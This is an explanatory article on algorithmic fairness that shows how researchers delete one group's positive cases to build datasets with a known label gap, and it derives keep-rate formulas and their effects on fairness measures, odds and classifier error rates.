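# Making fair datasets unfair by resampling: a test of whether fairness methods can repair known bias

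## Fairness measures, fairness methods and the missing answer key

Algorithmic fairness is the study, within machine learning, of whether automated decisions unjustly disadvantage some groups of people and how to correct them if they do. Much of the work concerns classifiers, programs that learn from records of past cases to sort new ones into two classes, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who will not. A classifier that learns from records skewed against a group tends to reproduce the skew. Researchers have published several hundred papers on methods to counter this. These fairness methods are changes to the data, the training or the predictions that are meant to reduce unfairness between groups.

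These methods are hard to test because the data that need fixing are usually the only data available. One way to test them is to start with a dataset in which two groups do about equally well, delete some of one group's successes, and see whether a method given only the damaged data can recover what a model would have learned from the undamaged data.

### How researchers measure fairness

Each record in such a dataset describes one person and contains features (such as age, education and past payments), the person's group, and a label, which is the recorded outcome. A positive label is the favourable outcome, such as "loan repaid" or "passed". A group's base rate is the share of its members with a positive label. A trained classifier adds a prediction for each person. Labels and predictions need to be distinguished because some measures can be applied to either.

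Take two groups, A and B, of 1,000 people each, with 500 positive labels in each. Suppose a classifier makes a prediction for all 2,000 people, with these invented results:

| Group | Positive label, predicted positive | Positive label, predicted negative | Negative label, predicted positive | Negative label, predicted negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| B | 300 | 200 | 50 | 450 |

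The demographic parity gap, often called the statistical parity difference, is the difference between two groups' shares of positive outcomes. The gap in labels is zero here because both base rates are 0.5. The gap in predictions is 0.15 because the classifier predicts a positive outcome for 500 people in A and only 350 in B. Researchers usually measure the gap on predictions. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 341 publications on fairness methods and found that 136 measured the gap on predictions and six measured it on labels.

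Equal opportunity requires groups to have equal true positive rates. The true positive rate is the share of people with a positive label whom the classifier predicts correctly. It is 0.8 in A (400 of 500) and 0.6 in B (300 of 500), a gap of 0.2. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates. The false positive rate is the share of people with a negative label whom the classifier wrongly predicts to be positive. It is 0.2 in A and 0.1 in B, a gap of 0.1. Authors combine these two gaps into a single number in different ways. Legast, Calders and Fouss (2025), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, report the larger gap, which would be 0.2 here, while the formula that Hort and colleagues give adds the two, for a total of 0.3. Equalized odds figures from two papers may therefore not be comparable.

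Accuracy, the share of predictions that match the labels, is 77.5% in the table. Accuracy, equal opportunity and equalized odds all compare predictions with labels, so they are only as reliable as the labels. A classifier that reproduces every label has a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds even if the labels are unjust. The demographic parity gap on predictions doesn't use labels, but it does depend on who is in the data.

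### What the methods do

Fairness methods act before, during or after training. The survey by Hort and colleagues includes 123 publications with methods that change the training data, 212 with methods that change the training procedure and 56 with methods that correct a finished model or its predictions. Some publications fall into more than one group.

Reweighing leaves every record unchanged and weights the training cases so that group and label are statistically independent in the weighted data. If group B has fewer positives than independence would imply, each positive case in B gets a weight above one and each negative case gets a weight below one.

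Massaging reaches the same balance by changing labels. A ranking model scores how likely each training case is to be positive. The method then relabels the highest-scoring negatives in B as positive and the lowest-scoring positives in A as negative, usually in equal numbers. It picks these borderline cases because changing them should reduce accuracy the least.

The simplest method is to drop the group attribute, the column that records who belongs to which group. But other features can stand in for it. Cardoso, Meira and colleagues (2019), in *A framework for benchmarking discrimination-aware models in machine learning*, give the example of a neighbourhood, which may carry information about race.

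A learning algorithm normally searches for the model with the smallest error. Under a fairness constraint, it considers only models whose gap on a chosen fairness measure stays below a limit. A related method adds the gap to the error as a penalty. Legast and colleagues left this family of methods out of their comparison, arguing that the double objective can lead a model to select weaker members of the disadvantaged group when stronger ones are available.

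The remaining methods adjust predictions or thresholds after the model is trained. A classifier typically produces a score and predicts a positive outcome above some cut-off, so one option is to give each group its own cut-off. Another is to reverse the least certain predictions in favour of B and against A. A third is to reverse predictions at random, with probabilities chosen so that both groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, with as little loss of accuracy as possible.

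All of these methods except dropping the group attribute make adjustments based on a quantity computed from the data, such as the gap in base rates or the difference in error rates. If the data give the wrong value for that quantity, the method will make the wrong adjustment.

### Why ordinary data cannot settle the question

The most popular dataset in fairness research is Adult, an extract from the 1994 US census used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Cardoso and colleagues put the gap between men and women in its labels at 0.19. Part of that gap may come from discrimination in pay, part from differences in occupation or hours, and part from the way the extract was made. Nobody knows how much each contributes, so there is no agreed list of the predictions a fair classifier should make. A gap like this, found in data as collected and with causes that are not fully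 known, is called a natural disparity.

The two kinds of distortion that matter most here are label bias, where everyone appears in the data but some labels are wrong, and selection bias, where the labels are correct but the selection of people is distorted. In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) illustrate label bias with an American health-care algorithm that used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for the patient's need. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on other patients with the same needs, so the labels understated how ill Black patients were. More tentatively, they illustrate selection bias with a fraud-detection model that the Dutch tax administration built on data that relied heavily on tips from the public. People may have reported foreign nationals more readily than Dutch citizens who had done the same thing.

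A dataset does not show which of its labels are wrong or which people are missing from it. The usual test procedure does not help either, because researchers split the data, train on one part and score the result on the other, and both parts have the same distortion.

If whoever compiled the data for groups A and B marked 200 of B's 500 positives as negative, the gap on labels becomes 0.2. A classifier that predicts the correct outcome for all 2,000 people is then only 90% accurate when scored against these labels. It also appears to violate equalized odds, because 200 of the 700 people in B with a negative label receive a positive prediction, a false positive rate of 0.29 against zero in A. A classifier that copies the recorded labels, mistakes included, scores 100% and shows no equalized odds gap. Only the demographic parity gap on predictions ranks the correct classifier as fairer, at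 zero against 0.2 for the copy.

Suppose instead that every label is right, but enough of B's positives are missing from the data to lower its base rate to 0.3. The correct classifier now scores 100%, but its predictions have a demographic parity gap of 0.2, so it looks unfair on the measure that was right in the previous case. Someone who doesn't know which distortion is present therefore can't tell which measure to trust.

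Legast and colleagues scored real classifiers on both a biased and an unbiased version of the same test data and found much the same pattern. Label bias distorted accuracy and equalized odds but did not change the demographic parity gap on predictions. Selection bias distorted all five measures they used, although the discrepancies did not grow as large.

This affects one of the field's best-known claims, the fairness–accuracy trade-off, which holds that a fairer model must be less accurate. A method that moves predictions away from a biased record and towards the correct outcomes will lose accuracy against that record, and many studies have treated this loss as a necessary result of fairness. Favier and colleagues call the trade-off false because it is measured on data that everyone involved assumes to be biased. Their objection applies when the aim is to predict what would have happened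 in a fair world, since accuracy against a biased record is then the wrong measure. They acknowledge that the trade-off is real when a model must satisfy a fixed legal limit on the gap while fitting the data as they stand.

Testing on more ordinary datasets does not solve this problem. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) ran seven fairness methods on 136 combinations of dataset and group attribute, drawn from 44 real datasets. The ranking of the methods varied across combinations, and no method was consistently best. This is good evidence that results from one or two datasets generalise poorly. It cannot show whether a method that narrowed a gap between groups also brought predictions closer to the correct ones, because nobody knows the correct predictions for these datasets.

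### Supplying the key by damaging good data

Researchers can create an answer key by deliberately damaging a dataset. They treat the original dataset as fair, introduce a distortion of known kind and size, train a model on the result, and score its predictions against the original. Here the distortion is the deletion of some of one group's positive cases, and the dataset that remains is called the unfair variant. Repair means recovering, from the unfair variant, the predictions that the original dataset supports. A method succeeds to the extent that it does this.

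There are other ways to get an answer key. Some researchers simulate everything, including the people, which gives them complete control but makes the data less realistic. Lenders and Calders (2023), in *Real-life performance of fairness interventions*, took real records of high-school students, with real exam results, and asked participants to guess from descriptions who had passed. The guesses supply biased labels and the exam results supply fair ones. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025), which presents a method for modelling bias explicitly, uses these data because both sets of labels are known and the bias comes from actual human judgements. But this is a single dataset, and researchers can't adjust the amount of bias in it. Adding bias to a real dataset keeps its real features and noise and lets researchers choose the amount of bias, but they have to assume that the original was fair.

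The practice grew from two works of 2019. Wick and colleagues constructed a fair dataset by simulation, added label bias and selection bias, and tested the resulting models on the unbiased data. Favier and colleagues set out to explain these experiments mathematically. Cardoso and colleagues instead fitted a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how the features and the label depend on one another, to each of three real datasets. They then lowered the disadvantaged group's probability of a positive label by a chosen fraction and drew new training data from the altered network. In their toy example, halving that probability from 0.20 to 0.10 widens the gap on labels from 0.17 to 0.27. They used the original data as the test set, but one of the three datasets was Adult, so that answer key already had a gap of 0.19.

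Tests of this kind were still rare in July 2022, when Hort and colleagues ran the last search for their survey. Of the 341 publications they surveyed, 324 reported experiments, which used 81 existing datasets in total. Adult appeared in 77% of the 324, and COMPAS, a set of records on American criminal defendants, in 51%. Synthetic data appeared in 54 publications. Only three publications modified an existing real dataset, and that category covers any modification made for testing, so even fewer may have deleted one group's positives.

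More recent tallies do not update those figures. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) covers 95 papers and again puts Adult first, with 48, but its table of datasets has no entry for synthetic or modified data. Legast and colleagues examined nine earlier comparisons of fairness methods. One included data with a known type of bias, and two had a fairer version of at least some of their test data. None based its main findings entirely on fair test data.

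More recent papers still use controlled bias. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reverses growing shares of the disadvantaged group's positive labels and tracks the effect on the models. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) benchmarks fairness methods on privacy-protected synthetic data. It uses Adult, COMPAS and a newer census dataset, and adds a generator that produces data with preset levels of label bias and group imbalance.

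## How one group's positive cases are deleted to reach a chosen gap

Building an unfair variant with a chosen gap in labels takes seven steps:

1. Choose the label to predict and the attribute that defines the groups, and decide which group will be B, the disadvantaged one. Record the two base rates, π_A and π_B.
2. Set aside the test rows and leave them alone from then on.
3. Choose the target gap, measured on labels.
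4. Compute the keep rate β, the probability that a positive case in B stays in the data.
5. Delete B's positive cases at random at that rate. Keep all of B's negatives and everyone in A.
6. Recompute the gap in the rows that remain.
7. Repeat the deletion with several random seeds (the numbers that fix a computer's sequence of random choices) and train a separate model on each result.

The researcher has to set aside the test rows before deleting anything, because the fairness methods are evaluated against this unaltered data. A purely random split can give the training and test sets different base rates, especially when a group is small. When a dataset has no split of its own, Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023), in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, avoid this problem by holding out 30% of each combination of group and label.

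The check in step 6 should keep the sign of the gap. *Trusting Fair Data* (2024), a paper on removing data to make a dataset fairer, uses the absolute value, which makes a gap of 0.2 in B's favour look the same as one against B.

### Computing the keep rate

Suppose B has n people before the deletion, of whom π_B·n are positive and (1 − π_B)·n are negative. Afterwards about βπ_B·n positives remain, along with all the negatives. Dividing the positives by the total cancels n and gives B's new base rate:

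βπ_B / (βπ_B + 1 − π_B)

The researcher wants this to equal a target rate t, which is A's base rate minus the chosen gap (t = π_A − gap). Setting the two equal and solving for β gives:

β = t(1 − π_B) / (π_B(1 − t))

Equivalently, the keep rate is B's target odds, t/(1 − t), divided by its original odds, π_B/(1 − π_B), where odds are the number of positives per negative.

In the running example, the 1,000 people in each group are the training rows, and the researcher has already set aside the test rows. B starts with 500 positives and 500 negatives, so the odds of a positive are 1. For a gap of 0.2, B's positive rate must fall to 0.3, which is odds of 3 to 7, so the keep rate for positives is 3/7, or about 0.43. The researcher keeps 214 of B's positives and deletes the other 286. B then has 714 rows, of which 30% are positive.

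Deleting 200 positives, a fifth of B, leaves 300 positives among 800 people. The base rate is then 0.375 and the gap is only 0.125, because each deletion also makes the group smaller. Marking 200 positives as negative produces a gap of 0.2, because everyone stays in the data.

The table repeats the calculation for other gaps, with A's base rate still at 0.5.

| Target gap | B's target base rate | Keep rate | Positives deleted | Rows left in B | B's base rate divided by A's |
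|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 91 | 909 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 167 | 833 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 286 | 714 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 375 | 625 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 444 | 556 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 500 | 0 |

The gap opens slowly at first and then quickly. The first 0.1 takes 167 deletions, and the last 0.1 takes only 56.

The formula also works when the groups start out slightly unequal. One of the datasets that Legast and colleagues treat as fair covers 7,632 students on an online social science course. Men are the disadvantaged group, with a base rate of about 0.46 against 0.49 for women. For a total gap of 0.2, the men's target rate is 0.29 and the keep rate is about 0.47. The existing gap counts towards the total, so deletion only has to add the rest.

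### Published procedures

The keep rate comes from *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019), a theoretical study of which fairness constraints can recover the best classifier from biased data. To model biased training data, Blum and Stangl draw people from the true population, give each one a true label, and then discard each positive case in B independently with probability 1 − β. They assume that the two groups have equal base rates before any cases are discarded. A more general version of the model has separate keep rates for B's positives and negatives, and can also mislabel some of the remaining positives.

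Sharma and colleagues used this model in an experiment on four real datasets, including Adult and COMPAS, and one synthetic dataset. They gave each of the two keep rates ten values, from 0.1 to 1.0, to create 100 versions of each training set, plus ten more with flipped labels. They repeated the experiment five times and scored the trained models on the original test set.

Only the ratio of the two keep rates affects the gap. In the running example, keeping 30% of B's positives and 70% of its negatives leaves 150 positives and 350 negatives. The base rate is again 0.3, but the group has 500 people instead of 714. Many of the 100 versions therefore do not put B at a disadvantage. In ten of them the keep rates are equal, so B's base rate doesn't change. In another 45, B loses a larger share of its negatives than of its positives, so its base rate rises. The averages that Sharma and colleagues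 report over all 100 versions thus combine bias against B with bias in its favour.

The two papers also differ in how they delete cases. Blum and Stangl in effect toss a weighted coin for each case, so the number left varies. In the running example, this would give a gap between about 0.18 and 0.22 in 95% of runs. The pseudocode in the paper by Sharma and colleagues samples a fixed proportion, which makes the gap exact apart from rounding. Even with a fixed proportion, each seed deletes different cases, so the trained models will differ.

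Legast and colleagues make their deletions cumulative, so anyone deleted at one level of bias is also missing at every higher level. One simple way to do this is to assign each positive case in B a single random number between 0 and 1 and keep the cases whose number is below β. Lowering β then removes more people without restoring any, so differences between levels depend less on chance. They also use the same split into training and test rows at every level.

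In all three procedures, the researchers choose how much to delete, and the gap follows from that choice. A target gap is best understood as a stopping rule added to this method, with the formula converting the target into a keep rate. Two papers on simulated data set the gap directly. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) adjusts the parameters of its simulation to hold the disparity in the dataset at around 0.25 to 0.28. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) includes experiments with a base rate difference of 0.2 between the groups, but that difference is part of the simulated population before any bias is introduced and does not come from deletion.

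### Limits of the method

Deleting positives can lower B's base rate only to zero, so the gap can never exceed A's base rate. If only 15% of A have a positive label, a gap of 0.2 is impossible. For Adult, *fairlabel correcting bias in labels* reports that the proportion of women who are high earners is 0.353 times the proportion of men who are. Combined with the gap of 0.19 that Cardoso and colleagues give, this implies a base rate of about 0.3 for men. The gap in Adult therefore can't go much above 0.3, however many high-earning women a researcher deletes, and about two thirds of that maximum exists before any deletion.

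The deletion also shrinks B, especially when positive labels are common. Legast and colleagues use a set of Portuguese school records in which 81% of the 266 boys passed. If girls had the same pass rate, opening a gap of 0.2 against boys would mean deleting about 137 of the 216 boys who passed, leaving fewer than half of all the boys. A method that then does badly on boys may be failing because of the gap or because it has too few boys to learn from. One way to separate these causes is to train a comparison model on data with the same number of boys removed regardless of whether they passed.

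The deletions also lower the overall base rate. In the running example it drops from 0.5 to 0.42, because 714 of the remaining 1,714 people are positive. The drop is smaller when B makes up less of the data. Men are 11.6% of the students on the social science course, so opening a gap of 0.2 there lowers the overall base rate by only about 0.015.

The gap is unreliable when groups are small. With 100 people in B instead of 1,000, coin-toss deletion aimed at a gap of 0.2 would typically produce one between 0.13 and 0.27. Deleting a fixed proportion of positive cases removes that noise, but not the noise from sampling the original groups. Two groups of 100 people drawn from populations with identical base rates of 0.5 will differ by 0.07 or more about a third of the time. A small dataset may therefore look balanced when its population is not, or the reverse.

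### Choosing the size of the gap

A target such as 0.2 is usually just a round number, but American employment law is another obvious source. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, explain that US law covers unintentional bias through disparate impact, which occurs when a selection process that appears neutral has widely different outcomes for different groups. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guideline, the four-fifths rule, is that a minority group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the majority's.

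The four-fifths rule is a ratio, but it is easily confused with a gap of 0.2. If A's base rate is 0.5, a ratio of 0.8 puts B's at 0.4, a gap of 0.1. If A's base rate is 0.9, the same ratio gives a gap of 0.18. The two thresholds coincide only when everyone in A is positive, so a dataset with a gap of 0.2 against B practically always falls short of four-fifths. With that gap, B's base rate is 78% of A's when A's is 0.9, but only 20% when A's is 0.25, so a researcher who compares datasets at the same gap should report the ratio as well. The rule is also meant for selection decisions, not for labels such as "loan repaid".

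Testing only one threshold can miss a sudden change in what a model learns. Suppose that half of the people in B have strong records and half have weak ones, and that two thirds of the strong half and one third of the weak half have positive labels. B's base rate is then 0.5, as in the running example. Before deletion, a classifier that uses group membership and minimizes errors accepts the strong half. Keeping only a fraction β of B's positive cases changes the odds of a positive label in that half from 2 to 2β. Once β falls below 0.5, negatives outnumber positives even among people with strong records, and the classifier with the fewest errors on the damaged data rejects everyone in B. Blum and Stangl illustrate this with a keep rate of one third.

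A keep rate of 0.5 corresponds to a gap of about 0.17. An ordinary classifier would therefore appear unharmed in a test at a gap of 0.1 and accept nobody in B in a test at 0.2. Neither result alone would show that the change is abrupt. Testing a range of keep rates shows where a method starts to fail, but evenly spaced keep rates do not give evenly spaced gaps. In the running example, lowering the keep rate from 1.0 to 0.9 widens the gap by less than 0.03, while lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 widens it by almost 0.08. It therefore makes sense to choose evenly spaced gaps and compute the keep rate for each.

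### Other routes to the same gap

Deleting B's positives is one way to create a 0.2 gap between the groups' base rates. Another is to delete A's negatives, which raises A's base rate and leaves B's unchanged. Legast and colleagues delete equal proportions of B's positives and A's negatives. They call this malicious selection because someone might do it to exaggerate the difference between two groups. A researcher can also copy rows instead of deleting them. The table shows how each method changes the running example.

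| Route to a gap of 0.2 | Rows in A | Rows in B | Base rate of A | Base rate of B | Overall base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete 286 of B's positives | 1,000 | 714 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.42 |
| Delete 286 of A's negatives | 714 | 1,000 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| Delete 167 of each | 833 | 833 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| Add 667 copies of B's negatives | 1,000 | 1,667 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.38 |
| Add 667 copies of A's positives | 1,667 | 1,000 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.63 |

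Deleting from both groups removes slightly more rows, but it keeps the groups the same size and leaves the overall base rate unchanged, so it is the best choice for studying the gap alone. But it also damages A's data, so a method can no longer rely on that data to learn how features relate to labels.

Blum and Stangl point out that discarding B's positives is functionally equivalent to over-representing B's negatives. The proportions within B are the same either way, but B makes up 42% of the data after deletion and 63% after copying, so a learning algorithm that minimises total error will give B's errors more weight after copying. Copying also keeps every record, which helps when B is small. The researcher needs to set the test rows aside before copying, or copies of the same person could end up in both the training and the test data.

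In *On the Cause of Unfairness*, Yao and Liu (2023) unbalanced the Adult dataset by copying men with positive labels, increasing their number in the training data by 200%. In the predictions of a logistic regression trained on this data, the demographic parity gap between men and women rose from 16.1% to 42.6%, and the gap in true positive rates rose from 31.4% to 63.7%. Yao and Liu do not give the gap in the training labels, but it would be roughly 45% if they added two copies of each man with a positive label. They were testing whether their method for tracing unfairness to particular training cases would identify the group they had inflated, and almost all the cases it flagged were men. Adult was already unequal before the copying, which did not matter for this purpose, but a test of repair would need a fairer starting dataset.

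Some forms of deletion do not create a gap. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* removes rows from the minority group regardless of label, in steps from none of the group to all of it, and *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* has a similar setting. This makes B smaller but on average leaves its base rate unchanged. Legast and colleagues also model self-selection, in which people in B with low scores are more likely to be missing, as when less qualified women do not apply for jobs in a male-dominated field. This removes mostly negatives, so B's base rate rises.

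### Resampling to close a gap

Researchers more often resample data to make a gap smaller. *Optimising fairness through parametrised data sampling* (González-Zelaya, Salas and colleagues, 2021) presents a method with a single setting, d, that runs from 1 to −1. At 1 both groups keep their base rates, at 0 both move to the average of the two, and at −1 they swap rates. The method then finds the ratio of positives to negatives that each group needs, using the same odds calculation that gives the keep rate. To reach those ratios, it can delete the favoured group's positives and the other group's negatives, copy the favoured group's negatives and the other group's positives, or do both.

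González-Zelaya and colleagues found that the best value of d depended on the fairness measure. They also found that equal base rates in the training labels did not produce equal rates of positive predictions on the Adult test data. Likewise, a gap of 0.2 in an unfair variant's labels will not necessarily give a gap of 0.2 in the predictions.

*Fair for a few* (2025) describes a rebalancing method with two settings, one for the disadvantaged group's share of the data and one for the other group's advantage in favourable labels. Deleting B's positive cases changes both quantities at once, so varying them separately would require a second setting, as in this method. The method also prevents the disadvantaged group from ending up with the higher base rate.

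Legast and colleagues provide the clearest case of deleting positive cases to reach a chosen gap, which they set at zero. In the school records described above, girls outnumbered boys and passed slightly more often. Legast and colleagues deleted 117 girls who had passed, leaving 266 students and 216 passes in each group, and used the balanced data as one of their fair original datasets.

Closing a gap by deleting more cases does not undo an earlier deletion. If a researcher takes the unfair variant of the running example and deletes A's positives and B's negatives until both base rates are 0.4, the gap in labels disappears, but the dataset loses another 346 people and both groups end up with a lower base rate than the 0.5 they started with.

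## What the deletion changes in the data and what it leaves intact

The researcher deletes B's positive cases at random, so among people in B who repaid their loans, someone with an excellent payment history is as likely to be deleted as someone with a poor one. The researcher can therefore calculate exactly how the deletion affects every probability a model could learn from the data.

### Everyone's odds fall by the same factor

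Suppose 100 people in B have identical features and 70 of them have positive labels. With a keep rate of 3/7, about 30 of the positives remain, along with all 30 negatives. The chance that someone in B with these features has a positive label falls from 70% in the original dataset to 50% in the unfair variant. The odds fall from 7/3 to 1, which is the original odds multiplied by the keep rate.

The same thing happens for any set of features. For people in B with features x, Bayes' rule gives:

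P(positive | kept, x) = P(kept | positive, x) · P(positive | x) / P(kept | x)

P(negative | kept, x) = P(kept | negative, x) · P(negative | x) / P(kept | x)

Dividing the first line by the second cancels P(kept | x). The chance of keeping a positive case is β whatever the features are, and the chance of keeping a negative case is 1, so:

odds in the unfair variant = β × odds in the original dataset

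Favier and colleagues prove this for selection bias in general, where the factor is the keep rate for positives divided by the keep rate for negatives. The rule also applies to the group as a whole, so the keep rate equals B's target odds divided by its original odds.

Multiplying everyone's odds by the same factor does not lower everyone's probability by the same amount. A probability p becomes βp / (βp + 1 − p), which gives these values for a keep rate of 3/7:

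| Original probability | Original odds | Odds in the unfair variant | Probability in the unfair variant | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99 | 42.4 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 3.86 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| 0.7 | 2.33 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The deletion hardly changes the probability of a positive label in near-certain cases. It distorts mid-range probabilities the most, where most accept-or-reject decisions are close. If the features determined the label completely, every probability would be 0 or 1 and the deletion would change none of them. Blum and Stangl point out that a learning algorithm with enough data would then still find the right classifier, however many positives were missing.

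### Rankings survive within B but not between the groups

Multiplying the odds by β changes their logarithm by ln β, or about −0.85 for a keep rate of 3/7. Logistic regression predicts this logarithm as the sum of an intercept, a term for the person's group and a weighted sum of the other features. The deletion therefore lowers B's group term by about 0.85 and does not change A's term or the feature weights.

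In *Equity-Directed Bootstrapping*, Bhat, Reeves and Goldman-Mellor (2021) derive this shift for any sampling that depends only on group and label. They also trained models to predict suicide deaths from records of emergency department visits in California. When their training data had equal numbers of positive and negative cases overall, the group term was 0.12 for White patients and between −1.06 and −0.69 for Black, Hispanic and Asian patients. When they sampled equal numbers from every combination of group and label, all four terms were between −0.31 and −0.22.

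Everyone in B moves by the same amount on this scale, so their order within the group does not change, but they can fall below people in A. For example, someone in B with an original probability of 0.65 ranks above someone in A with 0.6. After the deletion, the first probability is 0.44 and the second is still 0.6.

The deletion directly affects decisions. Suppose a model learns the unfair variant's probabilities perfectly and accepts everyone above 0.5. It still accepts people in A whose original probability was above 0.5, but people in B now need an original probability above 0.7. Bhat and colleagues show that, in logistic regression, shifting the intercept has the same effect on predictions as moving the cut-off, so a separate cut-off for B could in principle undo this effect.

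Dropping the group attribute spreads the shift unevenly across the features rather than preventing it. The combined odds for a given set of features are multiplied by 0.94 if 10% of the positive cases with those features belong to B, by 0.71 if half do, and by 0.49 if 90% do. A model without the group column will therefore tend to associate features that are common in B with worse outcomes.

The intercept shift is exact for the true probabilities, but a fitted logistic regression reproduces it only if the model has the right form. Fithian and Hastie (2014), in *Local case-control sampling*, give an invented example in which eating oatmeal protects most people from a rare disease but raises the risk for the 10% with a family history of it. A model that gives oatmeal a single weight cannot represent both effects. The weight is 1.4 when the model is fitted to the whole population, which makes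 oatmeal look harmful, but −0.83 when it is fitted to a sample with equal numbers of sick and healthy people, which makes oatmeal look protective. That sampling multiplies the odds by about 45, a far bigger change than a keep rate of 3/7 makes, so a reversal like this is less likely in the running example, though the feature weights could still change by smaller amounts.

All of this also depends on the deletion ignoring features. *Learning under Localized Minority Imbalance* (Hosseininasab and Shugan, 2026) studies data in which missing records do depend on features, such as bankruptcy data where small firms that failed are often missing but small firms that survived remain. The shift then differs between kinds of firms, and the ranking can change too.

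Some of the ranking survives if the deletion depends on features only to a limited extent. Suppose the keep rate for B's positives varied between 0.3 and 0.6 depending on their features. Two people in B would be certain to keep their order only if their original odds differed by more than a factor of two. Someone with a probability of 0.8 would still rank above someone with 0.6, but someone with 0.7 might not.

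The unfair variant alone does not show how large the shift was. Base rates of 0.5 in A and 0.3 in B could come from a population in which both rates were 0.5 and B lost four sevenths of its positives, or equally from one in which both rates were 0.3 and A lost four sevenths of its negatives. Hosseininasab and Shugan prove that nobody can separate the true probabilities from the shift without outside information. A researcher who made the deletion has that information, but someone working with a natural disparity usually does not.

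### Error rates stay the same, but accuracy and precision change

A classifier that is already trained has, on average, the same true positive rate on both datasets. That rate depends only on people with positive labels, and random deletion is equally likely to remove those the classifier accepts and those it rejects. The false positive rate also stays the same, because it depends only on people with negative labels, and none of them are deleted.

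Blum and Stangl use this argument to prove that, under their assumptions, the best classifier for the original population still satisfies equal opportunity on the biased data. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2024) extends the result to any classifier and any data distribution.

The classifier used earlier to illustrate the fairness measures correctly accepted 300 of B's 500 positives and wrongly accepted 50 of its 500 negatives. This is how its results for B change when the researcher deletes 286 positives:

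| Measure for group B | Original dataset | Unfair variant |
|---|---|---|
| Positives accepted | 300 of 500 | 128 of 214 |
| Negatives accepted | 50 of 500 | 50 of 500 |
| True positive rate | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| False positive rate | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Share of B accepted | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Precision (share of those accepted who are positive) | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Accuracy | 0.75 | 0.81 |

The classifier accepts half of A in both datasets, so its demographic parity gap on predictions grows from 0.15 to 0.25. Its equal opportunity gap stays at 0.2. Precision falls because B has fewer positives to accept correctly and the same number of negatives as before to accept by mistake. Accuracy rises because this classifier is right more often on B's negatives than on B's positives, and negatives now make up 70% of the group.

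This change in accuracy can lead a researcher to choose the wrong classifier. Suppose a second classifier has the same error rates in B as in A, with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2. Its accuracy in B is 0.80 on both datasets, while the first classifier's is 0.75 on the original data and 0.81 on the unfair variant. A researcher who uses the unfair variant to pick the more accurate classifier will therefore pick the one that misses more of B's positives.

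The error rates stay the same only on average. In the running example, a single random deletion would typically leave the first classifier with a true positive rate between 0.55 and 0.65. The variation is much larger in small test sets. Legast and colleagues use Portuguese school records that contain 216 boys who passed, so a test set made from a fifth of the records has about 43. Deleting 90% of them leaves four, and a true positive rate based on four people can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

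This may help explain why Legast and colleagues found that selection bias distorted equalized odds at all, though it was one of the two measures that varied least between their fair and biased test data. Their results also cover self-selection, for which the theory does not predict stable error rates.

The result also applies only to a fixed classifier. A model retrained on the unfair variant learns the lower probabilities, accepts fewer people in B and has different error rates.

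### Why a correct classifier looks unfair

On the unfair variant, a perfect classifier accepts 500 of the 1,000 people in A but only 214 of the 714 in B, because the other positives in B were deleted. This produces the demographic parity gap of 0.2 mentioned earlier, even though the classifier makes no mistakes. Blum and Stangl give a similar example with a keep rate of one half, in which the perfect classifier accepts half of A and a third of B.

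Real classifiers are not perfect, because features predict labels only partly. Here the gap comes from a change in the mix of people in B. In the earlier example, half of B have strong records and half have weak ones. Positive cases are more common among people with strong records, so the deletion removes more of those people:

| People in B | Original dataset | Unfair variant | Original probability of a positive label | Probability in the unfair variant |
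|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong records | 500 | 310 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Weak records | 500 | 405 | 0.33 | 0.18 |

(The numbers of people are rounded.) The share of B with strong records falls from 50% to 43%, but only because positives now make up a smaller share of B. Two thirds of the remaining positives and one third of the negatives still have strong records.

The correct model, which gives the original probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33, has an average prediction of 0.48 for the people left in B. If A is evenly split between strong and weak records, its average is still 0.5, a gap of about 0.02. If the model accepts everyone with a strong record, it accepts 50% of A and 43% of B, a gap of about 0.07. The same model was fair on the original dataset.

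Favier and colleagues use Jensen's inequality to prove that this happens in general. They apply it to the function that converts a probability in the unfair variant back to the original one. This function turns 0.3 into 0.5, a rise of 0.2, but it turns 0.79 into only 0.9, because high probabilities have less room to rise. Its graph is steep at first and then flattens out. For a function of this shape, the inequality means that converting each number and then averaging the results never gives more than averaging the numbers first and then converting the average.

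In the example, the average probability in B after the deletion is 0.3. Converting that average gives 0.5, B's original base rate. Converting 0.46 and 0.18 separately and then averaging over the people who remain gives 0.48, the correct model's average prediction on the unfair variant. The two results would match only if everyone in B had the same probability, which would mean that the features contained no information about the label.

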